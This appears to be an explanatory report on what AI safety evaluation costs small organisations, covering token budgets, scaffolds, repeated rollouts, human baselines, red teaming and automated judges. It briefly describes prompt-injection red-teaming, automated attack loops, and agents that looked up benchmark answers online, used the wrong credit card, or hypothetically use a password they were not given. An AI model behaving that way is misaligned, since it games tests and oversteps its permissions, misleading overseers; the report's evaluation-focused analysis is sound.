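# Barriers to AI safety evaluation for small organisations: cost, expertise and access to models

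## What does testing an AI system for safety require, and who counts as small?

A safety evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. Testers give the system questions or tasks, record its responses and judge them against a standard. They may test capability, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or propensity, meaning how likely a system is to behave in an unwanted way, such as lying about what it has done. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Buyers and governments use them to decide how far to trust it.

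The companies that build the most capable models run safety tests in-house, and several governments have set up institutes that run their own. Few other organisations do this work. In September 2026, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on independent verification, put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Demand for their work is growing. That month, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Firms that build products on other companies' models also need to do testing, and many of them have only a handful of staff.

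### The main kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare AI systems. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can rerun them on next year's model, and software can do much of the marking. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology about draft guidance, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every objective. Fixed tasks also become less informative if the questions were in a model's training data, as they may have been, or if all the leading models score near the top, at which point the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them.

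Red teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or software, to make a system behave harmfully. A red-teamer can respond to a refusal by rewording the request or lying about who is asking. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that expert red teaming gave deeper insight than automated tests but took so much human effort that its staff usually tried each scenario only once.

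Agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, need a different kind of test. The software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold. In one common test format, the agent must find a "flag", a piece of text that testers have hidden in a target computer system, so that a program can check whether it succeeded. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and testers usually want several per task because the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Providers price model use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. An agent that reads files, writes code and corrects its own mistakes uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question.

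### One evaluation from start to finish

A hypothetical company of ten people sells a health-advice chatbot, using a model it rents from a large developer. The company's app sends each customer's question to the developer's servers, along with the company's own instructions, and shows the reply. The staff worry that the chatbot will reassure someone who needs urgent hospital care.

The first step is to turn that worry into something measurable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a collaboration on testing between nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure and acknowledge what they leave out. For example, "Is the chatbot safe?" is too vague, but an evaluator could measure how often the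 chatbot omits advice to seek emergency care when the symptoms call for it. For more serious harms, this step expands into what the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling, in which analysts trace how a capability could lead to real-world harm. Detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which a small group is unlikely to have.

Next the company needs test items. NAAIMES recommends surveying public benchmarks, then checking what each candidate measures, how hard it is, and whether models may have trained on it. A benchmark made of medical exam questions would suit the company poorly, because its customers write in fragments and leave out important symptoms. So the staff write, say, 200 messages in their customers' style, and a doctor decides the right advice for each. Some messages must describe minor complaints, because otherwise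 a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get full marks.

The third requirement is access. The company can send messages to its own product at will, but it does not control the underlying model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists obstacles that include very low rate limits on requests and model updates during the evaluation that invalidate earlier results. A careful tester therefore records the model version and the date with every answer.

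Then the staff test the product exactly as customers use it, sending each message several times because the answers vary. Someone testing for a dangerous capability would instead work hard to bring out the model's best performance, with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Testers call this elicitation, and without it they may conclude that a model cannot do something when they have just asked badly. The AI Security Institute tunes its elicitation on one set of tasks and measures the result on another, since using the same tasks for both would inflate the score.

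The next step is to score the answers. The doctor could read them all, or the company could use an automated judge, a second model that marks the first one's outputs against written criteria. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, so the doctor would still need to score some answers, but fewer.

Suppose the chatbot misses six emergencies. To judge whether that is alarming, evaluators need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, such as how many emergencies a nurse on a telephone line would miss. They also need to know how closely the 200 invented messages resemble real ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

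The last step is to report what the tests found. If the fault lies in the rented model, the company should tell the developer, and perhaps others who use the same model, which can take a lot of work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Three of the twelve systems accepted anonymous reports.

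### The five inputs

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines the infrastructure of evaluation as computing, access to models, test data, tools, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep all of these available. Tools are often the smallest barrier for a small organisation, because the AI Security Institute and others give good testing software away. Small organisations tend to be short of skilled people, model access, test data, money for computing, and permission to test and publish.

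An organisation's computing budget limits how many test items it can run, how often it can repeat them and how long an agent may keep trying. It also limits scoring when the judge is a model billed by the token. The organisation needs skilled people to choose which harm to test for, write the items, and check and interpret the scores. Test data is a further constraint, because an organisation without suitable items must write its own or persuade someone to share theirs.

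Model access limits which system a tester can examine, how deeply, and for how long. Even well-connected evaluators run short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. According to NPR, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. Under the voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

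Testers may need permission both to run a test and to publish the results. A provider can close the account of a customer who tries to make its model misbehave, and researchers who do this may face legal threats. Testers who signed an agreement to get access may have given up some control over what they can publish.

Having enough of one input does not make up for lacking another. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects, including a study of AI for fetal ultrasound led from Barcelona. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans. The whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet no African institution designed the evaluation or carried out the analysis. Hardware was not the barrier, and Adan and colleagues point instead to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Easing one shortage can also create another. IrokoBench,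 a benchmark for African languages, relied for its computing on credits from five sources, each time-limited and each requiring a separate application. The credits saved money, but applying for them took staff time.

### A model and the product built on it

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A product (a "system" in the technical literature) adds components such as standing instructions, content filters, an interface and perhaps a search tool. A developer's test of the model leaves out much of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in *Under the radar?* (2024) that small changes to an application, including fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may override the model's safety features.

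The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that draws on more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts. The health-advice company could lose accuracy in the same way if it trained its chatbot to have a kind bedside manner, and the developer's published scores would not show it. If the company set the tone through instructions alone, it would have to test for itself whether the same happens.

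As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes, companies that deploy AI tools built by others need evaluations where the tools are used, but they rarely have the developer information to conduct them. Testing a product also does not fully show what the underlying model can do, because a filter may hide a capability that another customer's product will expose.

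### Small developers and small evaluators

How much trust a test result deserves depends partly on who did the testing. In first-party testing, a developer tests its own system. In second-party testing, it hires someone who works under its direction. In third-party testing, the tester is an organisation that neither developed the system nor works under the developer's direction. The health-advice company is hard to classify because it is a first party to its own chatbot but an outsider to the model inside it.

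A small developer is a firm or group with few staff that builds, adapts or deploys an AI system, often on a model made by another company. A small evaluator is a non-profit, academic group, start-up or public institute with few staff that tests systems made by others. For example, a hypothetical non-profit of four people might want to test whether a frontier agent stays within its limits. A frontier agent is one built on a model at or near the highest capability available. The non-profit might check whether the agent uses a password that it finds but was not given. The non-profit has no product, customers or contract with the developer.

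| Input | Health-advice company (invented) | Agent-testing non-profit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Money for computing | Short exchanges, repeated whenever the provider changes the model | Many long rollouts |
| Skilled people | A doctor, and someone who can design a test | Engineers who can build scaffolds and sealed-off test environments |
| Model access | Full use of its own product, little sight of the model inside | Whatever the developer sells or chooses to grant |
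| Test data | Real customer messages would be best, but they are private health information | New tasks, kept secret so that models cannot train on them |
| Permission | Free to publish about its own product, bound by the provider's terms when it attacks the model | Needs tolerance for hostile testing and freedom to publish the result |

Better information from the model's developer, such as what it tested and found, could make up for part of the company's shortage. Evidence on how small developers manage now is mostly second-hand. For example, in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), experts from large financial institutions noted that smaller ones may have less capacity to build or fine-tune AI in-house and may rely more on vendors.

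The non-profit needs independence as well as information, because its findings are of little use without it. Adan and colleagues treat three things as necessary for independence: freedom to choose methods and publish conclusions, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep testing as models change. Donated computing credits would help the non-profit run tests, but might weaken its freedom if they came from the company being tested. None of the twelve African projects had documented a standing arrangement that combined dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate.

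Published guidance helps both organisations less than its volume suggests. NAAIMES wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators and acknowledged that they "will often be resource constrained", but mainly covered automated tests of capability. It left out red teaming and tests of propensity, which the company needs, and referred readers elsewhere for tests of agents, the only tests the non-profit wants to run.

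Bengio and colleagues report that independent researchers and smaller organisations often lack the computing, money and infrastructure to study training methods as effectively as researchers inside AI companies. This finding does not measure the gap in testing, which may well be narrower because testing a finished model does not require training it again. They also report that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so a clean result from such a team is weak evidence that a system is safe. They add that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may let more researchers study highly capable systems. The four-person non-profit could practise on one, but if the agent it wants to test runs on a model whose weights are private, it would still have to ask the developer for access.

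## What does it cost to run an automated evaluation?

Because providers charge by the token for both input and output, a tester can estimate the computing bill for an evaluation before running it:

> cost = tasks × attempts per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + scoring + machine time

Output tokens often cost four to eight times as much as input tokens. Scoring costs almost nothing if a program can check the answer, and more if an automated judge has to grade it. Machine time, the rent for the computers an agent works on, costs little when the agent only browses the web but a lot when it has to train a model.

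Querying the chatbot would cost the ten-person health-advice company very little. Suppose it sends each of its 200 messages five times, and each exchange uses 1,000 input tokens, most of them the company's standing instructions, and 400 output tokens. At assumed prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, all 1,000 exchanges would cost $12, far less than the doctor's time.

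The four-person non-profit wants to test an agent, which costs much more. It plans to run the agent eight times on each of 100 tasks. Each attempt uses 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, which costs $5 at the same prices. The 800 attempts therefore cost $4,000 for one model, excluding scoring.

Agents use so many input tokens because a model stores nothing between steps, so the scaffold usually sends it the whole record of the task so far at each step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to that record, an attempt of 31 steps uses about a million input tokens, although the finished record is only 62,000 tokens long. Twice as many steps would use almost four times as many tokens. Many providers discount text that they have just processed, an arrangement known as caching. Cached tokens cost about a tenth of the normal price, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues note in *The Price of Progress*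 (2025). If nine-tenths of the non-profit's input qualified, its bill would fall from $4,000 to about $1,400.

The choice of model affects the cost even more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) listed the prices of nine models in September 2025. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75. With the same number of tokens, the non-profit's test would have cost $96 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and $15,000 on Claude Opus 4.1. A company building a product can switch to a cheaper model, but an evaluator has to pay for the model it wants to test.

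### What published agent tests have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, runs many agents through the same benchmarks and records the cost of each run. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. The average cost of a full run of a benchmark ranged from $13 for the cheapest to more than $450 for the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks called Online Mind2Web.

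The total would have been higher if the team had run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which they skipped because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. They also spent $1,000 on customer-service runs that they had to discard after discovering that the scaffold's worked examples included questions from the test. Even a tester with enough money can run into a provider's spending limit. Anthropic's default was $5,000 a month for customers in its highest tier, and larger runs needed special approval.

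The $40,000 figure is based on prices from 24 September 2025 and models that newer ones have since overtaken. Princeton University's *HAL* site has grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused adding new models to focus on measuring agents' reliability.

One of the nine benchmarks, GAIA, tests general-purpose assistants with questions that may require web searches, calculations and several kinds of file. HAL uses 165 of its questions. Hugging Face's overview *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run cost between $7.80 and $2,829, before any caching discount. The cheapest run used Gemini 2.0 Flash and answered 32.7% of the questions correctly, while the most expensive used OpenAI's o3 and scored 28.5%.

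These figures change as the leaderboard is updated. An earlier version of Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* table lists a run at $4.97, below the bottom of Hugging Face's range, and no runs above $1,686. More recently, Princeton reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178. The GAIA range shows how widely costs can differ for the same questions, but neither end of it is a good estimate for a tester starting today.

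OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimated in *PaperBench* that a 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 model cost $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. An automated judge added $66 per paper, for a total of $9,320 excluding machine time. Hugging Face puts the total at about $9,500. The judge was expensive because it checked each submission against a long list of criteria, using around 50 million input tokens per paper. A stronger judge was barely more accurate and would have cost $830 per paper.

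The PaperBench estimate uses prices from March 2025 and a model that is several generations old. It also covers one attempt per paper, whereas the published scores use three. Each agent had an OpenAI account loaded with $1,000 to spend on its experiments, so a small organisation running a similar test would need to limit the agent's purchases as well as its token use. Starace and colleagues released a version that skips running the code and costs about half as much, but o1's scores on it correlated only weakly with its scores on the full test.

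### Why the scaffold changes the bill

Running o3 on GAIA cost $2,828 with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Princeton University's *o3 Medium (April 2025)* results page shows that with a scaffold built for web research, o3 cost $136 and scored higher, at 32.7%. The general-purpose scaffold allows up to 200 steps per task, and each step resends the record of earlier ones, so long attempts cost far more than short ones. Scaffolds also differ in how often they retry failed actions, whether they prompt the model to check its work, and whether they present web pages as text or screenshots.

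Spending more on a run sometimes improves the score. In Princeton University's GAIA table, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% in a run that cost $1,686 and 30.3% in another that cost $273. DeepSeek V3 scored lower in its more expensive run, with 28.5% for $13 and 36.4% for $5. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling models to reason for longer before acting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

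Writers on evaluation costs often cite a comparison on Online Mind2Web, where one agent scored 42% for $171 and another scored 40% for $1,577. The two agents used different models and different scaffolds, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the ninefold difference in cost came from the scaffold. Better evidence of the scaffold's effect comes from Starace and colleagues, who kept the models the same and changed the scaffold so that agents could not stop early and had to work in small steps. The average score of o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

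This uncertainty makes safety testing more expensive. A tester trying to elicit a dangerous capability may have to try several scaffolds, whereas someone choosing an agent for everyday work can settle for a cheap one that does well enough. Using one general-purpose scaffold everywhere would usually save money, since it was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made. But scaffolds built for the task usually scored higher, so a tester who used only the general-purpose one could underestimate what the model can do.

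### What repeated attempts add

A single attempt at each task gives only a rough result. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each combination once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, which made repeats too expensive. Hugging Face calculates that running every combination eight times would have raised the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for one agent.

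The precision gained by spending more money depends on why the results vary. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured success rate is likely to be from the true one. With one attempt at each of n tasks and a success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, that is 5 percentage points. The true rate will lie within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so the non-profit could only say that its agent succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time.

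With k attempts at each task, the formula becomes:

> standard error = √((B + W/k)/n)

B is the variance between tasks, which is large when some tasks are much harder than others. W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeats shrink only W. Suppose the non-profit's agent has an 80% chance of success on half the tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. Then B is 0.09 and W is 0.16.

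| Design | Cost at $5 an attempt | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | $500 | 5.0 |
| 100 tasks, 2 attempts each | $1,000 | 4.1 |
| 100 tasks, 8 attempts each | $4,000 | 3.3 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited attempts | No limit | 3.0 |
| 800 tasks, 1 attempt each | $4,000 | 1.8 |

Running each task eight times instead of once multiplies the cost by eight but reduces the error by only a third. The non-profit cannot get the error below 3 points by repeating its 100 tasks, because another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. Spending the same $4,000 to run 800 different tasks once each would be much more informative, but someone would have to write the other 700. A tester who ran 100 tasks eight times and treated the results as 800 independent observations would report an error of 1.8 points, which is far too low.

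This reasoning assumes the tasks represent a larger set that the tester cares about. If only those 100 tasks matter, B drops out of the formula and eight attempts per task reduce the error to 1.4 points. Repeats are also more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because much of the difference in difficulty between tasks then cancels out.

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Hugging Face reports that one agent's score on a customer-service benchmark fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs of a task. If the agent had had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight runs for fewer than 2% of tasks. The 25% score suggests that it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, which the 60% average does not show.

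Rare misbehaviour may only show up when tasks are repeated. Suppose that the non-profit's agent has a 5% chance of using a password it was not given each time it attempts a task. Eight attempts would have a 34% chance of revealing this. To be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, the non-profit would need 59 attempts at that task, which would cost $295. Doing the same for all 100 tasks would cost $29,500.

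### Why falling prices have not settled the matter

Tokens have become much cheaper, but a newer model may use many more of them. To examine whether a small organisation could reasonably wait for testing to become affordable, Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks.

They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They estimated a factor of 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 11.7 for a set of competition mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on software repairs, is the closest of the three to the non-profit's work. Their estimate for it was 4.7, but they had only 21 data points, and the estimate was so uncertain that prices might not have fallen at all.

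Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible because the best models tend to be larger and to reason at greater length. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the cost of a record score rises tenfold. The range of 3 to 18 is uncertain because it is based on only five to seven frontier models per benchmark.

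The health-advice company therefore benefits from falling prices, as long as a model of fixed quality meets its needs. The four-person non-profit wants to test frontier agents, so it has to keep buying the most expensive runs. At the rates above, its $4,000 test would cost $400 to $800 a year later on a model of the same ability, and $12,000 to $72,000 on whichever model then led the field. These projections are loose, because Gundlach and colleagues left newer agent benchmarks out of their analysis. They did say that these benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive, and that the cost of testing had favoured private firms with the capital to do it.

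Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single mathematics benchmark cost roughly $20,000, and the model solved two of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the benchmark, which consists of problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave each model one attempt per problem and limited each attempt to $300 and 72 hours of working time. Four other models solved none. If all five models used their full allowance, the comparison cost about $102,000.

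A spending limit makes the bill predictable, but it can stop a model before it solves a problem it is capable of solving. Epoch AI also tried the same problems with GPT-6 Astra outside the benchmark's rules, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Together with the benchmark run, these attempts cost more than $220,000 and produced solutions to five problems. For three of the five, every successful attempt cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped it. In a safety test, a model that fails within the tester's budget might still succeed for a criminal group or a government that can spend more.

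### How far these figures apply to safety tests

Most published costs are for benchmarks that measure general ability, such as GAIA, Online Mind2Web and FrontierMath Erdős. PaperBench is closer to a safety test. Starace and colleagues suggest using it to measure how well models can work on their own, which is one of the risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind track in their safety policies. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a similar purpose. Hugging Face estimates that the machine time for one pass through RE-Bench costs $140 to $840, excluding tokens.

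Few published figures show what it costs to test for deception, misuse or unauthorised action. According to Kapoor and colleagues, people who evaluate agents rarely report what they spent. Some safety tests should be cheap, because checking whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request takes one short exchange. Safety tests of agents could easily cost more than capability benchmarks of the same length, because they may need several scaffolds and many repeats.

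A score alone is also less useful in a safety test, because the harm may lie in how the agent reached its answer. Kapoor and colleagues searched their records with an automated judge and found agents that had looked up the benchmark's answers online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Looking up the answers could appear in the scores as success, and using the wrong card as an ordinary failure.

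A more realistic budget for the non-profit would therefore include $600 to try three scaffolds on 20 tasks, with two attempts at each, and $4,000 for the main run. Using a judge with the same token prices to review all 800 records, at about 62,000 tokens each, would add a little over $200. The total would be about $4,800 per model, which the non-profit would have to spend again whenever a provider released a new version. Comparing three models would cost about $14,400. The non-profit would also have to pay someone to write the tasks, maintain the software and check the judge's findings.

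## How much human work does testing need, and what can software replace?

The non-profit's $4,800 does not cover human work such as writing tasks, attacking the system, measuring how well people do the same tasks and reading what the agent did. Few evaluators publish figures for this work, and those who do often give hours without pay rates, or a total cost without hours. The figures are still good enough to show which jobs a small organisation could afford.

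### Writing test items

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate in *TasteVal* that each task in their benchmark took about 30 hours to design and build. The benchmark has only eight tasks, which test how well a model plans and interprets AI experiments. Each task also had to withstand trial runs by agents, deliberate attempts to break it, and an attempt by a person.

At 30 hours each, the non-profit's 100 tasks would take one person about 20 months of full-time work (3,000 hours). The 700 extra tasks that would make its result much more precise would take nearly 12 years. These tasks allow up to 40 hours of work on a powerful graphics processor, and most agent tasks are simpler. But even at five hours each, 700 tasks would take one person about two years.

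Experts also make mistakes that other experts have to find. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, drew on 256 professionals with an average of 13 years' experience. People who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch and exposed minor problems in 10% of these tasks. The experts had also overestimated how long the work would take, with an average estimate of 1.70 hours per task compared with an actual average of 1.37. The check therefore took about 130 hours for a fifth of the benchmark.

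METR (2026) put the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Models now tend to beat such benchmarks within months, so evaluators have to keep paying for new ones. The health-advice company needs far less, about 17 hours of its doctor's time if deciding the right advice for each of the 200 messages takes five minutes.

### Red teaming by people

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that past exercises have involved from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 red-teamers. Few exercises have a published cost. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives one for its test of a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. Seven experts, recruited through a specialist company, worked for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted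 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. The average cost was about $7 per attack and $52 per successful attack.

That is four times the non-profit's computing budget for one model. Some of the work can be reused, since the researchers used software to replay the attacks on six models. But a replayed attack cannot adapt to the model being tested, so a new model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to a person who tries something else.

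Testing for some harms requires people with particular experience rather than skill in attacking software. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each spent 45 minutes trying to provoke harmful output, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. The sessions took about 15 hours in total, which a small organisation could manage. But the participants found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. A similar test would need a budget for breaks and support as well as pay.

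### Measuring human baselines

Hugging Face notes that METR collected 71 attempts by human experts when it built RE-Bench in 2024. The benchmark allows eight hours per attempt, so this human baseline could have taken up to 568 hours. At the red-teamers' rate of $139 an hour, 568 hours would cost about $79,000, compared with less than $1,000 of machine time for a model.

METR has since used human baselines to measure the length of tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, then averages the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses other evidence, including expert estimates, which is cheaper but open to the errors that *APEX-Agents* found.

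An evaluator can reuse a human baseline for every new model until the tasks become too easy. METR warns that its current tasks give unreliable results for models that can do work that takes an expert more than 16 hours. Harder tasks take people longer, so their baselines require more hours of work. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, would take 2,400 hours, more than four times as long as the RE-Bench baseline.

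Using fewer people saves money but makes the comparison between humans and models less reliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that small samples give noisy baselines, and asks evaluators to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for their eight tasks and paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed that baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run, so the human work was by far the larger expense.

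### Trials with novices

A model can answer expert questions about biology without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus, using low-risk materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

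Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

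The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

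Asking experts to predict the outcome would have been cheaper but misleading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 specialists and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, a large benefit that the trial did not find.

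The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of roughly 22,600 hours in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Adding a model to an existing trial is fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed, but participants who have learned the techniques can no longer serve as beginners.

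METR argues that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, rather than money. That may be true for a well-funded field as a whole, but the four-person non-profit would have to find $1.9 million and do nothing else for a year.

### How automated red teaming works

Automated red teaming replaces the human attacker with a model. The tester describes the behaviour to look for, and the attacking model writes a message designed to provoke it. An automated judge scores the target model's response. The attacking model then receives the response and the score and tries again, until the judge records a success or the budget runs out.

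Computing is cheap when conversations are short. Ten rounds need 30 model calls, ten each for the attacker, target and judge. If each call used as many tokens as one of the health company's exchanges, the attempt would cost about 36 cents, compared with $7 for each attack by the human experts. Longer conversations cost more, as they do with agents.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks using records from 1,674 users of 30 hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attacks were about five times faster than automated ones. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may already have been more skilled, so the difference in success rates does not show how much automation would help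 an ordinary tester. Mulla and colleagues, who work for the security company Dreadnode, recommend letting people devise the strategy and software carry it out.

Small teams can download several free testing tools. NVIDIA's garak works like a conventional security scanner. It runs a library of attacks on a model and checks the answers for signs of failure. It needs little setup, but the library is a poor guide to harms specific to one product. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies components for building an attack loop, so it needs someone who can write Python and choose a sensible way to score the answers.

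Anthropic's testing tools Petri and Bloom need less programming. With Petri, the tester describes a scenario in ordinary language. One model then plays the user in a long conversation with the model being tested and simulates any tools, and another model scores the transcript. Bloom takes a description of a single behaviour, generates many situations that might trigger it, and measures how often it appears. Both tools require enough model credits to pay for the models that run and score the test, as well as the model being tested.

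There is less evidence that the tools measure the right thing than that they save time. Microsoft reported that PyRIT had cut one exercise from weeks to hours, but this does not show that its scores were correct. Anthropic compared Bloom's judge with human labels on 40 transcripts and found a correlation of 0.86 for the best judging model. That is encouraging, but 40 transcripts are too few to show how the judge performs on a rare harm or in an unfamiliar field. Judges may also do worse in some languages.

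Software can write the test questions too. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, describes Aymara AI, a commercial tool that turns a written safety policy into test prompts and marks each answer as a pass or a fail. He used it to generate 25 prompts for each of ten policies and test 20 models on them. He still had to write the policies, add detailed instructions for one and supply handwritten examples for three. Average scores ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. This gap could come from the models, the prompts or the tool's marking, and a tester would have to read some of the answers to find out which.

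### What happens when the judge is wrong

Suppose the health-advice company expands its test to 10,000 answers, which would cost about $120 to generate at the prices assumed earlier. At three minutes per answer, the doctor would need 500 hours to check them all, so the company uses an automated judge.

Assume that 1% of the answers, or 100, are harmful. The judge catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags 80 harmful answers and 495 safe ones, 575 in all, and misses 20 harmful ones. The doctor can review the flagged answers in about 29 hours. Only 14% of them are harmful, because safe answers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If the company counted every flag as a failure without the review, it would report a harm rate of 5.75% instead of 1%.

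The company could use a stricter judge, or require two judges to agree before sending an answer to the doctor.

| Method | Answers the doctor reads | Hours | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 10,000 | 500 | 0, if the doctor makes no mistakes |
| Judge catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 575 | 29 | 20 |
| Stricter judge catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 1,580 | 79 | 5 |
| Two judges like the first must agree | 89 | 4 | 36 |

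The last row assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Two models with similar training may well misjudge the same answers, so the second would add little. For a chatbot that may miss medical emergencies, the stricter judge seems better because it finds 15 more harmful answers for 50 more hours of work.

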